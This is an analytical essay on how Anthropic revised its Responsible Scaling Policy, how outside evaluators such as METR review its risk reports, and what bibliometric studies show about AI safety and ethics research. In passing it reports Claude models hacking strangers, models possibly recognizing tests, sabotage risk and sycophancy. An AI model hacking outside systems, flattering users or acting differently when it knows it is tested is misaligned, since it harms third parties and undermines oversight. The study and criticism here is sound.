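|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
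| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause, adds public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The early breaches were small. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second fault was more serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic disclosed both faults voluntarily, but it responded to the late evaluation by doubling the time it allowed itself.

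Anthropic's safety promises first became expensive to keep in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon. As it had promised, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers, without waiting for proof that the model needed them. The filters cost money to run and sometimes obstruct legitimate biologists. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The new one also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own, such as a skilled engineer who decides to steal the model. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been right about the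 risk, but a standard binds a company less if the company can lower it just before having to meet it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. On February 10 it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy. The timing probably looks worse than it is, because a company doesn't rewrite a long policy in two weeks, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

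Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer stops while others carry on without good safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates its own plans from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

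This is a serious argument, and countries use the same reasoning when they refuse to disarm alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. It could reply that it expected governments to have imposed similar rules on everyone by now. Even so, the main change was in how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping its promise. It withdrew the promise before the promise had ever stopped it from doing anything, and it concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

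In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because publicity puts some pressure on a company. Anthropic announced the change, published the old and new texts, and accepted the bad press, whereas OpenAI let its compute pledge lapse without saying so. But the policy didn't bind Anthropic, which could rewrite it whenever it was willing to accept the criticism.

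Some of the remaining promises are definite. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review those reports once its models are capable enough. It describes its other targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company set this test and judged the result itself, but the test was hard. Another goal, which it reported meeting in April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects.

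Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to stop when a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 instead calls for sensible precautions: security research, central records of all important AI development, systematic tests of alignment, and a published report. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR estimated that Anthropic was close to that point this autumn. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that the company activated part of the policy in November.

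California's SB 53 makes some safety promises enforceable by letting the state fine large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to comply with laws like this one. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the state can't enforce, and that it contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally. Dario Amodei defends both the framework and version 3.0 of the policy as necessary for flexibility.

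### Restraint that cost something

Amodei answered Calvin in October with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety to its own detriment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes adopting strong biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Department of War. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

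Anthropic's clash with the military is the best example of a limit that held under pressure. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the military itself. Anthropic could have kept the military as a customer by changing a contract. But at about the same time, it dropped its promise to pause, so the evidence doesn't show that its principles always give way to money or that they never do.

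Its limits on Mythos are weaker evidence. In November Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic loses some Mythos sales, but it can sell Fable to most of those customers. The limits also protect it from being blamed for a spectacular attack. Delaying a model altogether costs more, especially if a competitor releases one in the meantime.

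After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

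Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it announced a pause. This counts against the view that its safety language never affects what it does. But it also shows why the promise mattered. Without it, Anthropic can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed condition for judging whether it resumed too soon. The announcement also concerned general release. Employees may still use unreleased models to build the next ones, which is the use that worries people most about automated research. How much Anthropic gives up by pausing will depend on how long the pause lasts, and it is only days old.

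Calvin's own list suggests how much weight to give the restraint. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, says that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business decisions that came before his appeal for a slower pace. That is true, but the complaint is that ordinary business involves racing. His "Race to the Top" theory is a better answer, though it would justify almost any purchase of chips.

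Amodei accepted some of the other criticism. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic had said that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The wording is a small example of how a company can use safety vocabulary to make an event sound less alarming, since a misconfiguration is a routine engineering fix, while bad goals might be a reason to stop selling the model.

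Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He doesn't accuse his former colleagues of lying. This explanation fits the record better than plain hypocrisy does. Anthropic has accepted losses when it could keep its place among the leaders, but it gave up the one promise that might have made it lose that place.

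### Who checks?

Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to let outsiders judge whether its models are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about should be low, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report includes Claude's review of this argument. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

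According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic had promised to maintain these filters as part of its protections. The breach seems to have been unintentional, and a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have published the gap.

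METR, the group that measures time horizons, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

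If the estimate of risk is low because the models have limited abilities, stronger safeguards need to be built before the models improve, whereas an estimate that is low because safeguards are already strong will still hold next year. Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so METR's agreement with the estimate for July is weak evidence about the risk a year later.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight." They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticize the argument but not inspect the systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

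METR had more access for its next review, which covered the section on automated research. Anthropic had promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and it now shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

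METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. A company worried about a race could reasonably want that, but so could one protecting trade secrets. METR said much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

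Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Benton, who was about to move from Anthropic's safety team to METR, illustrates the problem. But he also knows where to look for problems, and he left to hold the companies to account. METR's harsh criticism of the August report, published a month after Gyges's essay, suggests that social ties haven't silenced it. But in both autumn reviews, METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business.

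Cotra argues that a stricter auditor wouldn't be enough, because AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An accountant, by contrast, can check a balance sheet because people have agreed on what counts as a debt. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass the test.

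Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors can order a bank to change what it is doing, and the bank can't remove them.

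## What does AI safety research study, and which harms does it leave out?

Outside evaluators can check a model only for harms that researchers have chosen to study and learned to measure. Critics say that safety researchers study imaginary disasters and ignore people whom AI already hurts. Several teams have tested this claim by counting papers, and their results differ widely, mainly because they define "safety" differently.

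### Two definitions, two fields

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defined AI safety broadly. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They screened almost 2,800 papers, kept 383, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a photograph is blurred. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft safe, and that tying it to extinction puts off researchers who don't share that worry.

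The review's search method partly explains its result. In machine learning, "robust" usually describes a method that works on messy data, so a search for the word was bound to turn up papers about messy data. The review included only papers that stated a need for safe AI, which would have removed some of these. But it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on extinction appears, and its search ended in November 2023. It also excluded papers about one narrow application, which could rule out a study of a single hospital's triage software. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research is ordinary engineering. It is weaker evidence on whether this research helps the people AI harms, since a classifier that handles blurred photographs may still treat some people unfairly.

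In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, defined safety narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classify each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or everything else. Three of the conferences specialize in ethics. Most of what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found would have been classified as reliability.

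By this definition, safety grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but this alone doesn't show that safety grew at the expense of ethics.

### Do safety papers mention people?

Only 11% of the safety abstracts in the study mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. The safety share was about the same in 2020–22 as in 2023–25, although the field had grown enormously.

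Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, so a paper mainly about such harm will usually be classified as ethics. They also told the model that a mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract that warned of human extinction could be counted as mentioning none. Even among the ethics abstracts, which are defined by their focus on harm to people, 22% don't mention it, so abstracts evidently leave out much of what motivates a paper.

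Silva and Oduro knew that their definitions would produce some of their results. Their main subject was racism, especially against Black people, and for it they added three checks meant not to depend on the labels. They looked at how often safety papers mention race at all, what words papers about race use for the harm they describe, and where those papers appeared.

Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both classes, 254 papers treat race as an important topic, but only three of these describe the harm in the language of safety. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers in the study but 55% of the 254. The four machine learning conferences published 30 of the 254, although they published 76% of all the papers.

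The first check isn't really independent, because the definitions assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics before anyone searches the safety papers for race. The second is better, but the model that judged the vocabulary had been told each paper's class, which may have influenced its judgments. The third is the strongest, since a conference's list of accepted papers doesn't depend on anyone's definition of safety. It shows that research on race rarely appears where most safety research does. However, none of the checks concerns harm to people in general, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap between 11% and 78% would remain under a different definition.

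A second language model agreed with the first in 85% of cases on whether an abstract mentions social harm. When the two disagreed on any of the main labels, one of the researchers read the abstract and agreed with the first model 73% of the time. The labels are therefore reliable enough to show large differences but not small ones.

Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and mere bias "follows whose harm is at stake." Their numbers fit this theory, but the pattern could also arise because people who study racial bias send their papers to conferences whose reviewers know the subject. The study coded race but not age or disability, so it can't show whether safety researchers neglect Black people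 more than they neglect other groups.

The companies' own safety frameworks are better evidence that the line has consequences. Silva and Oduro point out that most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. A model that routinely gave Black tenants worse housing advice wouldn't trigger any safeguard under such a framework. But NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which an independent ethics committee has to review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

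### Harm from products in use

A harm can also go unstudied because it appears only after a product is on sale. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release, and left most research on bias to the universities.

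Strauss and colleagues' best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI deal with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. The totals cover all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, so they include work on topics such as making models run faster, which nobody would expect to address these areas.

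They found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords included "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss an abstract about doctors and patients. It also included papers that have nothing to do with risk. Only 18% of the finance papers were also safety or reliability research, and a method for predicting share prices would have counted as high-stakes if its abstract said "financial". The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

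Comparisons between companies and universities are more reliable, because the same search terms applied to both. The universities published a little more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole (16% against 12%), but they preferred safety topics that researchers can study without tracking how a product is used after release.

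Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk. Counting can't separate the two, since a company worried about lawsuits and a company worried about extinction would both publish little on copyright. But universities did only slightly better in the high-stakes areas, and they have much less reason to protect anyone's profits. A simpler explanation for the universities' results is that they lack the data, since only the companies have the records of what users ask and how the models answer. The companies may also study these records without publishing the results. The count also excludes system cards, in which companies describe many of their tests of new models.

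Strauss and colleagues want companies to share such records with accredited researchers, and compare this to the reports that banks must file about suspicious transactions. The law protects a bank that files a report in good faith. An AI company that found its chatbot was making teenagers miserable has no such protection, so its lawyers would have good reason to keep the finding secret.

### Deskilling and addiction

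In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for mentions of two harms that develop slowly in users. Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving the task to a machine, and addiction here means compulsive use of a chatbot despite the damage. They searched the documentation for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the papers at leading AI conferences. Hate speech, illegal content and factual errors came up regularly. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, over 2,000 concerned safety, but only ten concerned cognitive or mental health. Among papers from 2022 to 2025, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

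Chalkidis and Søgaard put safety's share of papers in 2025 at about 12%, nearly double Silva and Oduro's figure for many of the same conferences. They counted any paper that matched one of their safety keywords, which include words for toxic language and misinformation. Anyone who quotes a figure for the size of AI safety should therefore say whose definition it uses.

Ten papers is probably an undercount. The search for addiction used words such as "addictive", "dopamine" and "over-reliance", but not "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them. Chalkidis and Søgaard list flattery among the causes of addiction, so they missed research on a cause they name. They also covered only AI conferences. A study they cite on doctors who got worse at colonoscopy after getting used to AI assistance appeared in a medical journal, as one would expect. Their finding that these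 harms are neglected therefore applies only to technical AI researchers.

The evidence for the harms themselves is still limited. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users by researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most studies of such harms rely on what people report about themselves at one point in time. These limits are a reason for more research, especially since they estimate that over a billion people already use generative AI.

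They suggest several reasons for the neglect, including regulation, profit and industry's influence on universities, but say that the list rests heavily on their own perception. The most convincing reason is that some harms are much easier to study than others. A researcher can spot a racial slur in a single reply, but has to follow someone for months to find out whether he has forgotten how to write a letter. Researchers can prefer the quicker experiment without believing in an apocalypse. Silva and Oduro's figures support this practical explanation, because 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and only about 1% study people.

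Money is also a factor, because a company would earn less if its chatbot told users to log off. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose time limits for vulnerable users and note that chatbots already cut people off after a certain amount of use, at least on free plans.

### Catastrophe is rare too

Silva and Oduro found that very few safety papers were about the end of the world. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, two about control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to), and one about biological risk. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the total, which is evidence against the claim that safety researchers neglect ordinary people because they are preoccupied with the end of the world.

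Most of the other safety papers are about interpretability (35% of all safety papers), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (19%), or training models to behave as intended (18%). These shares are consistent with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's observation that most technical safety work has no deep connection to catastrophe.

The 1.3% figure makes published safety research look less like the work of an apocalyptic sect. Critics can't easily argue both that the field is obsessed with killer machines and that its papers are mostly about the inner workings of language models. But the figure also means that defenders can't cite more than two thousand papers as proof that scientists are working hard to prevent extinction.

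The true figure would be higher than 1.3% if it included research published elsewhere. The study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears. It also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of whether a model can help make a weapon might well be published. It gave each paper one main topic, so a paper on detecting signs of deception inside a model would probably count as interpretability. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will eventually catch a deceptive model, but counting topics doesn't separate their papers from those of researchers who are just curious about how models work.

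Critics should also be careful about saying that research on discrimination is missing, because some of it appears in law journals or comes from sociology departments. Anyone who explains the lack of papers on deception by saying that they appear elsewhere has to accept the same explanation for the lack of papers on hospitals.

The trend within the field is clearer. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, and by 2025, as chatbots came into general use, most were about attacking or constraining them. The most theoretical topic, agent foundations, which studies idealized rational agents and is close to Yudkowsky's early interests, fell from 18% of safety papers to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro say that it almost disappeared, but the number of papers barely changed, from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. It seems that about as many people as before are working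 on it, and that the many newcomers are working on other topics.

### Do the two camps work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and labeled each by whether it used terms from a safety list, an ethics list, or both. Then they drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

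This leaves out a large group in the middle. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists and so counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller's own percentages suggest that these people dropped out of the calculation. They report that safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. For each collaboration between the camps, that implies 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The overall share within a camp would then be

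(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

The overall figure of 83% leaves no room for collaborations that include a mixed author, so the researchers must have either excluded mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they excluded them, the 83% describes only the less mixed half of the field.

There is still some separation, since 83% of collaborations stay within a camp and only about half would if people in groups of these sizes chose their co-authors at random. But specialists in any subject tend to write with each other. Roytburg and Miller don't give a comparable figure for other pairs of subjects, such as machine translation and computer vision, so we can't tell whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

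Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the split between safety and ethics, since in most academic fields a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else.

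Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. They connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly less likely to be connected in this way to another ethics researcher than to someone from the supposed rival camp. Ethics research looks more like many small groups that don't know each other than one closed group.

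The labels are another weakness. Silva and Oduro classified some of the same papers as Roytburg and Miller. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels, and they put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. The network might look quite different under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety.

Roytburg and Miller nevertheless sensibly suggest testing for both kinds of harm at once. For example, a benchmark, or standard test, could require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and also to treat different groups fairly. Developers can currently do well on one and ignore the other.

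### Do safety tests measure safety?

A benchmark is useful to safety researchers only if it measures something besides the model's capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether existing benchmarks do. The title is their term for presenting an ordinary improvement in ability as progress in safety. Most of the paper's researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the complaint came from inside the field.

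They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models, a method called principal component analysis. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they calculated, for each safety benchmark,

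capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capability score, safety score)

They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on their capability and safety scores. A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative result means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
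| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for people of different age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not falling back on a stereotype when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
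| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct and the pursuit of power in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So the first four benchmarks in the table measure capability about as well as tests designed for that purpose. A company that trains a larger model can expect a better score on TruthfulQA without doing any safety research.

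An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. People are better off if a chatbot repeats fewer medical myths. But companies want capable models, so that kind of improvement will probably come anyway, and it gives little reason to fund a separate field. The case for safety research is stronger for problems that persist as models get more capable. Sycophancy is the clearest example in the table, since it got worse. In April 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users too much.

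Three of the five benchmarks at the bottom of the table concern bias. Ren and colleagues define safety research as work toward goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Reducing bias fits that definition better than some work that has always been called safety research, such as teaching models to give answers that people prefer.

The definition can also mislead, because a benchmark may be independent of capability only because it is bad. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is any good. With only 26 models, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to nearly 40% in either direction, so the three results for bias are compatible with no relationship. The choice of benchmark also matters within a single topic. Another part of BBQ, in which the text gives the model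 enough information to answer, has a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's designers meant this part only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

The models in the study are now old, and many were small. The weakest had only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the strongest had over a hundred times as many. Correlations across such a wide range may not hold among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability, so researchers should repeat the test on them.

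One of its conclusions has held up well without a repeat of the analysis. Researchers had used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test ways of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores had a 77.7% correlation with capability and said that GPQA was really a capability test. Leading models now answer most of its questions correctly. If the scores measured progress in supervision, the problem of supervising very capable models would be nearly solved, and hardly anyone in the field thinks it is.

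Their criticism is also one reason Silva and Oduro count general gains in reliability separately, which keeps their total for safety low. Ren and colleagues wanted every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability, so that readers could judge whether a better score reflected more than general capability. The correlation is easy to calculate once the models have been tested, and a company that announces a safer model could publish it in the same table as the score.

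## Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

Counts of papers show what researchers study, but the displacement claim also depends on what they would have studied if nobody had worried about extinction. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* told readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." They may have feared that the public would stop caring about today's risks, that money and researchers would go elsewhere, or that governments would lose interest. Voters can worry about biased software and extinction at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a minister can drop a subject that voters still care about.

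### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested how warnings of catastrophe affect public concern. One group read five news headlines, with opening sentences, only about AI's existential threats. A second group read five only about its immediate risks, a third read five only about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. They ran three studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

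Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no result for that study.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
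| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anyone, about three of the 69 would look statistically significant by chance (0.05 × 69 = 3.45), so they adjusted for this. Only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 below them remained significant after the adjustment. The warnings therefore made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about ordinary harm. In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

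The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it is larger than any of the increases. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and Study 3, which had more participants, found a small increase. The drop was probably due to chance, though half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

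Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. They may have been reporting a general sense of alarm instead of estimating how many people would suffer.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't settle the rest of the displacement claim because it added headlines without removing any. A newspaper that leads with Coxon's resignation has to move another story off the front page, and readers can't worry about a faulty benefits system they have never heard of. Participants could also rate both dangers a nine, whereas money and legislative time given to one danger can't go to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

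### Which warnings move people to act

Extinction warnings could use up the public's willingness to act only if they moved people, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found them less compelling than other messages about AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs came first, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

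This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that extinction warnings move nobody. It also measures what people pick in a survey, not whether they later call their representative. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist did this for mental health, and a badly written one could have done the same for extinction. The test also came before Coxon's post. The response to that post doesn't refute the ranking, but it makes it harder to say that extinction warnings never reach the public.

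Two of the paper's four writers work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and all four want governments to deal with catastrophe too. They suggest campaigning about jobs and children first. Such a campaign might win laws on testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it could get no further than age limits for chatbots. A critic might call the plan manipulative, since it recruits parents for a cause that isn't mainly about their children. But it would bring more attention to present harms, contrary to the displacement claim.

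### Money

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders who together gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Estimates also depend heavily on what they include. For example, Coefficient Giving's figure for its own funding in 2024 is larger than the newsletter *Closing the Gap*'s total for the entire field's external funding that year.

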